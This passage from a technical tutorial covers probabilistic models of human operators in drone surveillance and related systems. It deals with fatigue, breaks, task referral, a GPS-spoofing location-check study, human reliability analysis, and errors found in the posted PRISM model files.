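The tutorial's main example has no human operator, but it shows how uncertainty about probabilities can change the best route. A drone crosses a grid of 5 by 6 cells in gusty wind, and the planner maximizes the probability of reaching the goal without hitting an obstacle. The straight route runs up the first column, beside the obstacle. The other route goes round the far side, where there is more room but the wind is less well known. Each kind of gust has a probability of about 0.1, with a margin of error that grows from column to column. When the margin is 0.02 in the first column, the probability lies between 0.08 and 0.12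 there and between almost 0 and 0.2 in the fifth.

If the wind is known exactly, the detour is attractive because the straight route has one cell where the drone crashes with probability 1/9 before it gets past. As the uncertainty margin grows, the detour's worst case deteriorates faster than the straight route's, and beyond some point the straight route has the better guarantee. A planner who used only the average of 0.1 would miss this change.

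Separate limits for each state also fail to capture how the operator's choices in different states are related. An operator who is cautious at w2 is probably cautious at w6, but a robust MDP of this form allows a worst case in which the operator is cautious at one and reckless at the other.

*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) starts from a learned human strategy and lets it vary. Participants had to steer a simulated drone to three regions in a fixed order while avoiding two restricted zones and enemy drones. The method inferred a strategy from their behaviour, based on the distances to the nearest zone, the enemies and the next region. On its own, this strategy violated the mission's specification with probability 0.496. The study then repeated the synthesis with altered versions of the strategy, limiting how far each could depart from the original.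 Such a limit is easy to explain to a planner, but the planner still has to decide how far a real person might stray.

### What the guarantee costs

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues advise choosing the most appropriate model for an application over the most expressive one. For the operator's routes, that depends on whether a weaker assumption changes the drone's plan or only the time a planner can promise. In the table for w2, only the time changes. The drone follows the same plan in every row with a finite time: it flies to w2 first, continues through r7 or r9, and returns from r5 or r6. A planner who promises 450 units instead of 395 therefore doesn't have to change the flight plan, and is still right if the operator picks r7 somewhat less often than the logs suggest.

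The plan for the cautious operator with fixed habits, by contrast, relies on the operator to pick r2 at w6. If the operator starts picking r3 every time, a drone that keeps returning to w6 for another choice never finishes.

Giving the operator too much freedom can also make the result useless. In the game, the operator chooses the angle at which the drone leaves each waypoint, even after delegating the choice of road. Feng and colleagues allow this because the operator may know which angle gives the best picture. But in the model the angle affects only danger, so this freedom can only weaken the guarantee. On a mission to cover all six waypoints, the worst-case operator picks an angle inside a zone when the drone leaves w3 or w5. The guaranteed probability of avoiding every zone is therefore 0, compared with up to 57% when the angles are random. Nobody expects an operator to steer into a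 zone on purpose, and a modeller could prevent this by removing the dangerous angles from the operator's options wherever the map shows them.

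## Deciding when to consult, relieve or alert the operator

The strategies computed so far control only the drone. They can route it to suit a slow operator, but the operator still has to judge every image, however tired they are. A strategy can also control the operator's workload by setting when the system asks for a judgement, makes the decision itself, offers a break or sounds an alert.

### Actions that change the operator's state

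In the model, each of these choices is an action that can change the operator's variables and has a price.

| Action | Effect on the operator | Price |
|---|---|---|
| ask | the attempt adds to fatigue | loiter time if the image is bad |
| decide alone | none | the machine may accept a bad image |
| break | fatigue falls | the time the break takes |
| alert | attention rises, but workload may rise too | annoyance and distraction |

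In the surveillance file, a break needs one new command in the operator module,

`[rest] !stop & t=0 & s=0 -> (k'=0);`

and a line in the "time" reward structure that adds b units for each `rest`. A matching command in the drone's module can restrict breaks to times when the drone is circling a waypoint.

This command lets the strategy choose between sending the next image and resting the operator. The operator chooses the roads, but the strategy chooses when to rest the operator because in a real system the software would decide when to offer a break. To model operators who sometimes refuse a break, the command can leave `k` unchanged with some probability.

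Modelling the "decide alone" option takes more work because the file has no state for a bad image that the drone accepts as good. If the drone could approve its own images without penalty, the fastest strategy would never consult the operator. A modeller would have to add a reward structure that counts undetected bad images and limit that count with a `multi` query.

### When a break pays

Suppose the operator is tired, n images still need approval, and a break restores full accuracy. The break then lowers the average number of attempts per image from 1/(fq) to 1/q. If each loiter takes L units, the break saves

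L · (1/f − 1)/q

units per image. With f = 0.7, q = 0.85 and L = 10, the saving is about 5 units, so a break of b units pays if

b < 5n

With four images left, the break must take less than 20 units.

The rule assumes that the operator recovers fully and stays rested until the mission ends. But with a fatigue threshold of 10, a break provides only ten rested attempts. Each saves 0.43 loiters, so one break can save at most 43 units, however long the mission is.

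A short break can be better than waiting for full recovery. If fatigue fades exponentially, as in the hospital model, and halves with every 10 units of rest, the best break with five images left lasts about 8 units. It removes a little over 40% of the fatigue and saves 13 units of loitering. Removing 90% of the fatigue would take 33 units, more than the 25 units of loitering that even a full recovery would save.

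On the surveillance map, a break would rarely help. The shortest route needs five images, so a break is worthwhile only if it takes less than 25 time units. One leg of flight takes 60, so an operator who could recover that quickly could do so during the flight, unless other work fills the time. Breaks are more useful when loiters take longer. If each loiter took 60 units, a break before five images could last up to about 150 units and still be worthwhile.

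A colleague with an average accuracy of q₂ can also take over, which saves 10 · (1/(fq) − 1/q₂) units per image. A fresh but less skilled colleague with an accuracy of 0.75 still saves 3.5 units per image, so with four images left, the handover is worthwhile if it takes less than 14 units.

Workload also affects when a break is most useful. If workload stays the same throughout a visit, a break saves an operator with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 about 4.8 units per image under low workload and 5.4 under high workload, so the timing hardly matters. For an operator with accuracies of 0.5 and 0.1, a break saves 8.6 units under low workload and 43 under high workload, so this operator should rest just before a busy phase.

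### Strategies computed with a model checker

An attacker can steer a drone off course by shifting its GPS position in steps too small for its other sensors to detect. An operator can spot this by comparing the live camera picture with the map at the reported position, but each check takes attention from other work. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues use PRISM-games to compute where the drone should fly and when it should request a location check.

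The state contains the drone's reported and true positions on a 10-by-10 grid. The drone moves in one of eight directions, and the attacker can turn each move by up to 45 degrees. The probability that a check succeeds depends on both positions, because some places are easier to confuse than others.

The drone's strategy must not depend on its true position, because a real drone would not know it. The model ensures this by having the drone make several moves and ask for a check before the attacker chooses how to distort those moves. The objective is to maximise the probability that the drone reaches an intermediate target and passes a location check there without entering a hazard zone on the way.

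Checks become less reliable the longer the drone flies without one. In the case study, a check after six moves required a relatively small detour and was almost as reliable as one after seven or eight. The drone had to be allowed more than four checks to guarantee it any chance of reaching its final target under the worst attack. This guarantee assumes that the attacker does nothing during the first stretch of the flight.

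Looking further ahead makes the model much larger and slower to build. The model has 948 states when the check comes after three moves and about 2.2 million when it comes after eight. Building the larger one took 92 minutes.

To find out how people make these checks, Elfar and colleagues ran low- and high-workload missions in which 36 participants made 641 attempts. Participants compared road patterns in 59% of attempts and were wrong in 15% of those. In the rest, they relied on terrain (20% wrong) or landmarks (19% wrong). The model's success probabilities come from a separate survey, in which people rated how similar pairs of places looked.

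Elfar and colleagues present the budget of checks as a limit on workload. In their model, however, neither workload nor repetition affects the operator's accuracy, so a tenth check is as reliable as the first. A planner can use the model to find the minimum number of checks needed, but needs other evidence to set an upper limit.

A follow-up test suggests that time pressure affects people's choices. Participants saw pictures of the target and two other places, one that an attacked drone might reach on the shortest path and one that it might reach on the safest path. They had to pick the place that was harder to confuse with the target. People with enough time tended to pick the one from the safest path, as the model predicts. People under tight time limits showed no clear preference and said they had mostly picked the upper picture without inspecting the lower one.

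*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes a controller for cars that keep to their lane automatically at up to 60 km/h. Such a car sometimes has to ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which can mean stopping in a motorway lane. The controller is meant to avoid this by keeping the driver attentive enough to respond, mainly through alerts.

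The model has three levels of driver attention (attentive, semi-attentive and inattentive), two alerts that can each be on or off, two speeds, and a controller that is either active or inactive, which gives 48 states. When attention drops, the controller chooses one of eight combinations of alerts and speed, and a timer lets it try again if the driver does not become attentive. The controller needs a fixed choice for each of 16 situations, so there are 8¹⁶, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, possible controllers.

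The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, in which each transition has a rate instead of a probability per step. For example, a rate of 2 per second means an average wait of half a second. Three reward structures add up the annoyance from alerts, the risk and the progress made over a four-hour drive. Storm computes the three expected totals for each controller. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far, searches for controllers that offer a good compromise between the three. The search took 99 seconds on a small desktop computer.

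Storm's totals for each controller it checks are as reliable as the model. But the search covers only a small fraction of the possible controllers, so a better one may exist. Calinescu and colleagues described the project as work in progress and had not yet tested the complete system with drivers. They also found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive, and the model needs this time for each combination of alerts and speed.

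### Strategies without a model checker

In another line of research, a machine classifies a series of cases and refers some to a person. These designs use optimisation or machine learning, and researchers test most of the results by simulation.

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, consider a batch of objects on a radar screen, each hostile or not. The machine estimates the probability p that each object is hostile, then decides which objects to refer to the operator so as to minimise the expected cost of errors. The operator's error rates depend on the number w of objects they receive.

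The solution uses a referral index,

R(p, w) = (expected cost if the machine decides) − (expected cost if the operator decides)

For any fixed w, it is best to refer the w objects with the highest indices. The program tries every permitted w and keeps the one that saves the most. Kaza and colleagues prove that this method is optimal for a single batch if the operator's error rates are correct.

In their experiment, participants had two minutes per round and a decision tree to follow. Followed correctly, the tree detects 87% of hostile objects and misclassifies 4.6% of the others. Kaza and colleagues found that a simple rule roughly matches the measured error rates. In this rule, a participant needs 12 seconds per object and so completes ten, and the system classifies the rest by something close to a coin toss. Their costs are 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a missed hostile object. These figures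 give the following referral indices:

| Machine's estimate that the object is hostile | Index with up to 10 objects | Index with 15 objects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.04 | 1.69 |
| 5% | 0.17 | −1.05 |

An object the machine is unsure about is worth referring to the operator, whether the operator has time to spare or is overloaded. If the machine is nearly certain, referring the object helps little when the operator has time to spare, and an overloaded operator would do worse than the machine.

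The first experiment measured error rates at loads of 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects. The second compared the optimal strategy with one that always refers seven randomly chosen objects. The optimal strategy had a significantly lower average cost among the 14 participants included in the analysis (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²).

However, a strategy that ignores what the machine has seen is a weak baseline. In simulations, a strategy that referred a constant number of objects, but chose them by their indices, did almost as well as the optimal one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing the right objects to refer rather than from varying their number. Kaza and colleagues also warn that varying the load may cause stress and fatigue.

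They also excluded everyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment. The measured error rates may therefore be too low for the people who struggle most with a high load. Participants could rest between rounds, so the experiment provides no evidence about fatigue.

Seraj, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Fatigue and task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification*, add fatigue and extend the problem to ten batches of 20 tasks. Fatigue has four levels, from 0 to 3, and an operator who reaches level 3 does not recover. If a batch has one to five referrals, an operator at level 1 recovers to level 0 with probability 0.3 and rises to level 2 with probability 0.2. If it has more than 15, the same operator rises to level 3 with probability 0.6.

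The problem is an MDP, but its state includes everything the machine observes about a batch, so there are too many states to list. Because batches are independent, the program needs to store only the expected future cost for each fatigue level and stage. It estimates these values from 1,000 sampled batches. Seraj and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the correct values as the number of samples grows.

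Seraj and colleagues compared this strategy, which plans ahead, with one that considers current fatigue but ignores how referrals affect it later. The two performed about equally over a few batches, but the strategy that planned ahead had clearly lower costs over ten. In their example runs, it referred fewer tasks early on and kept the operator out of fatigue level 3, while the other strategy drove fatigue to that level.

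The numbers chosen for this model make planning ahead more useful. With five referrals, a rested operator is right 81% of the time and one at fatigue level 3 only 53%, while the machine alone is right about 74% of the time. A single careless batch can therefore make the operator almost useless for the rest of the session. Because the model has only four fatigue levels, a modeller could also put this strategy into PRISM and compute the probability of reaching level 3, which the average cost does not show.

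*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that receives one image at a time and either classifies it or passes it to an expert. The state consists of the image and the number of images the expert has handled so far. This counter works like `k` in the drone model, except that the expert's accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. The objective is to maximise accuracy while keeping the expected number of referrals between a lower and an upper limit.

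A neural network learns the strategy by trial and error. During training, penalties grow whenever the network refers too many or too few images. Zhang and colleagues tested it on four image collections with simulated experts. They averaged accuracy over every possible division of work, from sending all images to the expert to sending them all to the machine. In each case, the best competing method assumed constant human accuracy.

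| Test | Fatigue-aware strategy | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (100 classes) | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Emotions in photographs | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Mouse bone | 86.1 | 84.6 |

The strategy helps more when the expert tires faster. On the everyday objects, when the methods had been trained on the expert's fatigue pattern, its advantage was 0.8 points for an expert who stayed accurate and 5 points for one who tired quickly.

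Zhang and colleagues also ran a test based on published data from radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings. The fatigue-aware strategy again performed best. The experts were simulated, and the test used images of colon tissue instead of mammograms. The simulated experts never recover within a session, and difficult images tire them no more than easy ones.

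The limits on referrals apply to the average over many sessions, so the learned strategy could still overload an expert in any one session. A designer who needs a firm limit would have to enforce it separately, for example by removing the option to refer once the counter reaches the maximum.

### When an intervention makes things worse

An alert can add to the workload of the person it is meant to help. Suppose that, in the drone model, an alert cancels fatigue for the next attempt but makes workload high. If an operator's accuracy is 0.9 at low workload and 0.8 at high workload, the alert raises it from 0.595 to 0.8 when they are tired but lowers it from 0.85 to 0.8 when they are rested. If the two accuracies are 0.5 and 0.1, the alert lowers accuracy even when the operator is tired, from 0.21 to 0.1.

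The car model could represent a distracting alert through the rates at which the driver gains or loses attention. These rates depend on the car's speed and which alerts are active, but not on how many alerts the driver has already ignored. If drivers get used to an alarm, it will work less well late in a four-hour drive than the model predicts. Adding a count of recent alerts would fix this, but the model would need more states and more data on drivers.

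Consulting the operator less often can also backfire because, as Calinescu and colleagues note, people find it extremely difficult to stay attentive while overseeing an automated system. The two referral models that include fatigue omit this effect. In Zhang and colleagues' model, images that the machine handles have no effect on the expert, and in Seraj and colleagues' model, a light load helps the operator recover. A strategy can therefore leave the operator idle for a long time, and the model still assigns them full accuracy on the next request.

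A minimum load is a partial remedy. Kaza and colleagues allow for one, and in their experiments nobody received fewer than six objects per round. Zhang and colleagues apply their lower limit on referrals to whole sessions, so a strategy could meet it by referring 50 images in a row and then none. To prevent this, the model would need to track the time since the last request and lower the operator's accuracy as that time grows.

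A sound strategy can do harm if it relies on a wrong estimate of the operator's state. A break that takes b units saves 5n units over the remaining n images if the operator is tired, and nothing if they aren't. When the drone is unsure, the break is therefore worth taking only if the probability that the operator is tired exceeds b/(5n). For a 15-unit break with four images left, that threshold is 75%.

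Now suppose that a sensor, which is right 83% of the time for both tired and rested operators, indicates fatigue. If half of all operators are tired at this point in a mission, the probability that this one is tired is 83%, and a break saves time on average. If only one in five is tired, the probability is 55%, and a break wastes time on average. The same reading should therefore lead to different decisions early and late in a shift.

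In the car, a neural network predicts whether the driver will respond to a request to take over (with 96% accuracy), how quickly (93%) and how well (83%). Calinescu and colleagues consider this sufficient because their design is for cars that can always bring themselves to a safe stop. They also plan to assume a lower level of attention whenever the sensor data fall outside the range in which tests have shown the network to be robust. This reduces the risk of missing an inattentive driver but causes more unnecessary alerts, with the side effects described above.

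Their controller model treats the estimated level of attention as the true level, so the computed risk does not include the network's mistakes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe later work from 2024 that includes the uncertainty of such learned components in the verification. Driver attentiveness is one of its applications.

The drone can count the operator's attempts exactly without a sensor, but the fatigue threshold of ten attempts is an assumption. If the operator stays fresh for thirty attempts, a break after the tenth wastes time because the operator is not yet tired.

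## Where the numbers come from and how a model is tested

Feng and colleagues used fictional values for the operator because they had no real data and mainly wanted to demonstrate the method. A model with such values can show whether a result rises or falls when an input changes, by how much, and where the best plan changes, but it can't predict how long a real crew will take.

### What a planner has to measure

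| Input | Possible source | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under low and high workload | training logs, experiments | someone has to record the workload at each attempt |
| Fatigue threshold and discount | experiments with long watches | practice improves accuracy while fatigue lowers it |
| Choice of roads | logs, cognitive task analysis | few choices per mission |
| Delegation probability | logs | operators may delegate more when busy |
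| Duration of a loiter and a leg | flight logs | wind |

Published averages may not fit a particular operator. Feng and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which introverts did better than extraverts at detecting things by eye, and other work in which accuracy varied with age and experience. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* notes that engineers can model a machine because they design it, but have to draw on psychology, neurology and sociology to model a person.

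A training log normally contains the operator's verdicts. These are enough to predict loitering, but a second person has to judge the accepted images again to find out how many are useless.

Estimating fatigue from a log is harder, because less accurate operators make most of the late attempts. For example, two operators who never tire might each have to collect five good images. One has an average accuracy of 0.85 and almost always finishes within ten attempts, while the other has an average accuracy of 0.15 and needs about 33. If an analyst pools their logs, accuracy falls from 0.41 over the first ten attempts to 0.15 afterwards, which looks like a fatigue discount of 0.37. Comparing each operator's late attempts with their own early ones avoids this error.

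Accident statistics cannot replace a log, because the drone model needs the share of attempts that fail, including the many failures that cause no accident. For example, *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a US government figure that attributes 94% of road crashes to driver error. That figure is only the share of crashes that involve an error.

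### Human reliability analysis

When there are no logs, engineers can estimate error rates from a description of the task and its conditions. The nuclear industry and other safety-critical fields use this approach, called human reliability analysis. Older methods treat a person much like a component that fails at a known rate. A later one, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), also considers what kind of thinking the task requires. According to Xiao and colleagues, scarce high-quality data and reliance on expert judgement continue to limit the field.

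Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021), in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, combine CREAM with PRISM. An analyst first rates nine working conditions, including time pressure, time of day, experience and the number of simultaneous goals. Each counts as +1 if it improves performance, −1 if it reduces it and 0 otherwise. If S is the sum of the ratings, the probability of an error is

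P = 10^(C + aS² + bS + c)

where C, a, b and c depend on the type of thinking. For interpretation, which means making sense of what one has observed, they are −1.3495, 0.0041, −0.2046 and 0.2244. The formula gives these error probabilities:

| Type of thinking | Good conditions (S = 4) | Neutral (S = 0) | Poor (S = −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 0.2% | 1.6% | 19% |
| Interpretation | 1.3% | 7.5% | 57% |
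| Planning | 0.2% | 2.5% | 41% |
| Execution | 0.1% | 1.0% | 18% |

If a failed attempt counts as an error of interpretation, the drone operator's accuracy is roughly 0.925 in neutral conditions. Too many simultaneous goals lower S to −1 and accuracy to 0.88, and adding an unfavourable time of day lowers them to −2 and 0.80. If both workload levels are equally likely, the unfavourable time of day reduces average accuracy from 0.90 to 0.84, a discount factor of 0.93. This is a much smaller reduction than Feng and colleagues' factor of 0.7, but the comparison covers only part of fatigue because time on watch is not one of the nine conditions. Every condition also has the same weight, because only the sum affects the estimate.

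Bolton and colleagues add these probabilities to a task model, a tree of activities and actions with rules for when each may begin, repeat and end. Each activity or action is a state machine that is ready, executing or done. An error is a transition that breaks the rules, such as skipping an action, repeating one or doing it too early. Their translator converts the tree into a PRISM module and adds four modules per task, one for each type of thinking. At each step, these modules draw "error" or "no error" with the probabilities from the formula. The person can follow the rules only if none of the relevant draws is an error, and can break them only after an error.

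If the analyst leaves the conditions unrated by omitting S, the translator defaults to 10^C, which gives an interpretation error a probability of 4.5%. If the analyst rates them neutral (S = 0), the probability is 7.5%. The modelled person is therefore more reliable when the conditions are unrated than when they are rated neutral.

Bolton and colleagues tried the method on two cash machines. One dispenses the money before it returns the card, which makes people more likely to forget the card, and the other returns the card first. They assumed S = 4, because most people know cash machines well. The task model was 76 lines long, and its translation was 834. Exhaustive checking ran out of memory after more than 24 hours on a computer with 128 GB, so they used 25,000 random runs, which took 37 seconds.

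For the machine that dispenses cash first, the model predicts that a person leaves the card behind in 4.5% of runs. Experiments on this type of slip in other tasks found a rate of about 5% when the design encourages it. The probability of leaving either the card or the cash was 7.3% for the cash-first machine and 6.4% for the other, so the method ranked the two designs as expected.

The agreement between 4.5% and 5% is weak evidence. Changing one of the nine ratings so that S is 3 instead of 4 raises the four error probabilities by 50% to 76%, which would probably push the prediction to 7% or 8%. The result also depends on how many wrong steps the analyst's task model allows, because the simulation chooses among them with equal probability after an error. Bolton and colleagues say their predictions seem high and argue that ranking designs correctly matters more than the absolute figures.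 A correct ranking is enough to choose between two cash machine designs, but a planner with a deadline needs the absolute figure.

### What a hundred images establish

Suppose that a log shows 85 good images in 100 attempts. With n attempts, an observed share q̂ and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the average accuracy q:

[ q̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √( q̂(1 − q̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

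Here the interval for q runs from 0.77 to 0.91. Since m = (1 − q)/q, the mean number of repeat loiters per visit lies between 0.10 and 0.30. The upper end is three times the lower, but at 10 time units per loiter the difference is only 2 units per visit. This difference raises the expected mission time from 485 to 495 units over the five images of the shortest six-waypoint route.

Whether this is precise enough depends on the question. Suppose the middle route on the small map must take no more than 10 units on average. Its expected time is 8 + 5m, so m must be at most 0.4 and q at least 0.714. A hundred images are enough to show that a rested operator meets this limit, since they do so at every value in the interval. They are also enough to show that an operator who is tired from the start, with f = 0.7, misses it, because that operator's accuracy is at most 0.64.

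They don't settle whether the middle route stays on the Pareto curve for the tired operator. It stays there only if the tired accuracy is above 0.579, which requires a rested accuracy above 0.827, and 0.827 lies inside the interval. If the observed share stayed at 85%, the planner would need about 1,000 images before the whole interval lay above 0.827. Even this estimate assumes that f is exactly 0.7.

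The same log also provides little evidence about the effect of workload. Suppose the attempts were split evenly between low and high workload, with 45 good images out of 50 under low and 40 out of 50 under high. If workload had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The interval for q assumes that the attempts are independent and that the log has the same mix of workloads as the mission. If every attempt in the log comes from a quiet afternoon, more images from that afternoon won't correct the estimate for a busier mission.

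### Sensitivity analysis and parametric checking

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the answer changes when an input changes. The simplest version varies one input at a time over its plausible range. The next table does this for the six-waypoint route, with the operator tired throughout. The base case uses q = 0.85, f = 0.7, 10 units per loiter and 60 per leg. It takes 514 units. The range for accuracy comes from the hundred images, and the other ranges are assumptions.

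| Input | Range | Expected mission time |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy when rested | 0.77 to 0.91 | 523 to 509 |
| Fatigue discount | 0.6 to 0.8 | 528 to 504 |
| Time per loiter | 5 to 20 | 497 to 548 |
| Time per leg | 50 to 70 | 434 to 594 |

The two durations matter most and are also the easiest inputs to measure. But varying one input at a time can hide interactions between inputs. If a loiter takes 60 units instead of 10, varying accuracy over the same range changes the mission time by 86 units instead of 14.

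Running the model checker again for every combination of inputs soon becomes slow. Parametric model checking keeps some probabilities as symbols and returns a formula. For a Markov chain it can do this by removing states one at a time and redirecting the transitions that passed through them. For one visit by a rested operator, this works as follows:

1. Remove the two workload states. An attempt now succeeds with probability (p_l + p_h)/2.
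2. Remove the "bad image" state. A failed attempt now leads straight back to a new attempt and costs 10 units.
3. Remove this loop. The expected loiter time is 10 · (2 − p_l − p_h)/(p_l + p_h).

Once the formula is known, another operator can be evaluated by substituting a new value. In an MDP, each formula holds only while the same strategy remains best, so the parameter values are divided into regions, each with its own formula. For example, when time and risk have equal weight, the middle route on the small map is best above an accuracy of 0.8 (m = 0.25), and the direct route is best below it. Larger models can produce very long formulas, in which case it may be quicker to solve the model at selected values.

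### Updating the numbers during a mission

An operator may perform worse than usual on a given day, and an old log cannot show this. A drone can correct its estimate of the operator during flight by adding new verdicts to the old ones, but it also has to determine how much weight to give the old log.

Suppose an operator with the log above gets only 2 good images in 6 attempts on the first flight of the day. If each old attempt counts as much as a new one, the estimate becomes 87/106 = 0.82, and the drone stays on the middle route. If the planner counts the log as only 20 attempts, because days differ, the estimate becomes 19/26 = 0.73, and the drone switches to the direct route. Because the log's weight can change the route, someone has to choose it deliberately, ideally based on how much the operator's accuracy has varied from day to day.

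*Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to change the plan itself during a mission. Its example is a vineyard in Portugal where people harvest grapes, robots monitor the vines, and either can photograph leaves to identify the variety. A conventional planner, which ignores chance, first finds a workable plan. The method then adds success probabilities and retries to turn the plan into a parametric probabilistic model. A heuristic search uses a model checker to evaluate candidates and produces a set of good compromises between cost and the probability of success.

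When a task fails or a requirement changes during the mission, the system has three options:

- pick another plan from the set it has already computed
- repeat the probabilistic search, if the original plan is still workable
- plan again from the beginning

Keeping several plans ready would also let the drone's computer respond to a new estimate of the operator's state without solving the whole model in flight.

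In the vineyard model, photographing leaves adds 5 units of fatigue for a worker and uses 1 unit of battery charge for a robot, on a common scale from 1 to 5. The success probability depends only on who does which task (0.99 for the worker and 0.97 for the robot), so a tired worker in the model is as reliable as a rested one. The robot may retry up to ten times. If its attempts were independent, a single retry would raise its success probability to 0.9991. They probably aren't, because Vázquez and colleagues list hardware failures and communication errors among the causes of failure, and a camera that is broken on one attempt is likely to be broken on the next.

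### Errors in the posted files

Correct inputs don't help if the code differs from the intended model. The code in PRISM's files for the surveillance mission differs in several places from the paper and from the comments in the files.

The most serious problem is the coding error in PRISM's game file, noted earlier, which lets a tired operator succeed in every attempt under high workload. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 and a fatigue discount of 0.2, a visit should take 4.9 repeat loiters on average, but in the game file it takes 0.7. The ordinary MDP file has the correct line.

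Both files also test `k<=COUNTER`, which allows the extra rested attempt. This saves at most 4 time units per mission at f = 0.7 but can save 40 at f = 0.2.

The drone also keeps its old waypoint `w` and angle `a` on a road, although they are 0 there according to a comment in both files. In the MDP file, a drone that leaves w5 through the restricted angle therefore adds 1 to the "ROZ" total if it flies straight to w4, 2 if it returns to a waypoint by r3, and 3 if it takes r4 and r5 to w2. Keeping these values also splits each road point into 16 states, one for each old waypoint and angle, and these states behave identically in any query about time alone. In the game file, the old angle carries over to the next waypoint, so a drone that leaves w2 by angle 1 also arrives at w3 by angle 1.

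A few extreme inputs expose these errors, because the right answer is then obvious. The last column comes from tracing the commands by hand.

| File and settings | Query | Should be | File gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game: both accuracies 0, `del` = 1 | `<<p1>> Pmax=? [ F w1&w2&w6 ]` | 0 | 1 |
| MDP: both accuracies 1, `fd` = 0, `COUNTER` = 0 | `Pmax=? [ F w2 ]` | 0 | 1 |
| MDP: both accuracies 1 | `Pmax=? [ F r!=0 & w!=0 ]` | 0 | 1 |

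In the first test, the operator can never take a good picture, yet the drone completes the mission once the operator is tired. In the second, the operator should be useless from the start but gets one good picture. In the third, the drone is on a road and at a waypoint at the same time.

The second outcome in the faulty game line should be `s'=2`. The fatigue tests should read `k<COUNTER` and `k>=COUNTER`. Every command that takes the drone from a waypoint onto a road should also set `w` to 0 and, in the MDP file, set `a` to 0 as well. The game file keeps the angle in a separate module, so its reset has to go in that module.

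Another difference in the game file affects its trade-off curves. The expected-time query ends when the drone arrives at the last waypoint, but the trade-off query adds up time until the model stops, which happens only on the next leg. Its totals therefore include one more accepted image and one more leg, which add about 62 time units when the accuracies are 0.9 and 0.8. A user can detect this by comparing the expected-time result with the lowest time on the trade-off curve, since the two should be equal.

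It is unknown whether Feng and colleagues made their published charts with these files, but their chart of mission time against delegation gives some evidence about the faulty game line. If the operator's accuracies are 0.9 and 0.8, the curves for f = 0.2 and f = 1 should be more than 50 units apart at full delegation. With the error, they would be less than 15 apart. The chart's time axis, which ends at 500 units, also fits the faulty line better than the correct one. This doesn't prove that their version had the error, since they may have cropped the axis.

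### Comparing a model with the real system

Tests like these compare the code with the intended model. Checking whether that model is right requires comparing it with something outside it. Van Paassen, Bolton and Jiménez did this for Paparazzi, an open-source ground station for drones, in *Checking formal verification models for human-automation interaction*.

In their model, an operator launches a surveillance drone, starts its tasks, watches the battery and orders the return. The model contains no probabilities. The battery drops in steps of 0.1 volts, each equal to about 18 seconds of engine use. The operator checks the battery at least every five steps, or about 90 seconds, and orders the drone back when it falls below 10.2 volts. The model checker proved that the drone always lands at the proper site. When they lengthened the interval between checks, the model checker found a flight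 that ended elsewhere.

Van Paassen and colleagues then replayed example flights from the model checker on the real ground-station software, which was connected to a simulated drone. A script pressed the buttons that the modelled operator would press. Every flight could be completed this way, and they compared the battery levels at the end.

| Flight | Model (volts) | Simulated drone (volts) |
|---|---|---|
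| Normal | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| Area survey first | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| North-east wind | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| South-west wind | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Strong south-west wind | 10.2 | 10.0 |

In four of the five flights, the simulated drone had less charge left than the model predicted, by up to 0.4 volts or about 72 seconds of flight. The researchers call the differences relatively small. No flight came near the 8.9 volts at which the battery is dead, so the errors did no harm here. The comparison is not fully independent, because the researchers took the durations of the flight segments from a flight in the simulator.

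No human operator took part, so the study tests only the model of the machine. The model's main assumption about the operator is that they check the battery at least about every 90 seconds. It enforces this with an artificial button that the operator must keep pressing for the flight to continue. Paparazzi has no such button, so a distracted operator could forget to check.

Models of other systems have been compared with people. Crandall and colleagues made one such comparison, although they built their simulation from the same participants' logs. Bolton and colleagues report that an earlier method, which puts CREAM into PRISM with a simpler task model, accurately predicted the probability of undesirable outcomes in community pharmacies. That is closer to the test the drone model needs, although a pharmacy differs greatly from a drone mission.

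For the surveillance mission, a fair test would estimate the inputs from one set of flights, record the predictions, and then fly new missions. Counting loiters is better than timing flights because wind affects flight times. On the six-waypoint route, the model predicts 0.9 repeat loiters for a rested operator and 3.4 for one who is tired throughout, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.4. About nine missions in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. To tell a fatigue discount of 0.7 from one of 0.8, the experimenters would need about 65 missions with each kind of operator, and more if people differ in how quickly they tire.
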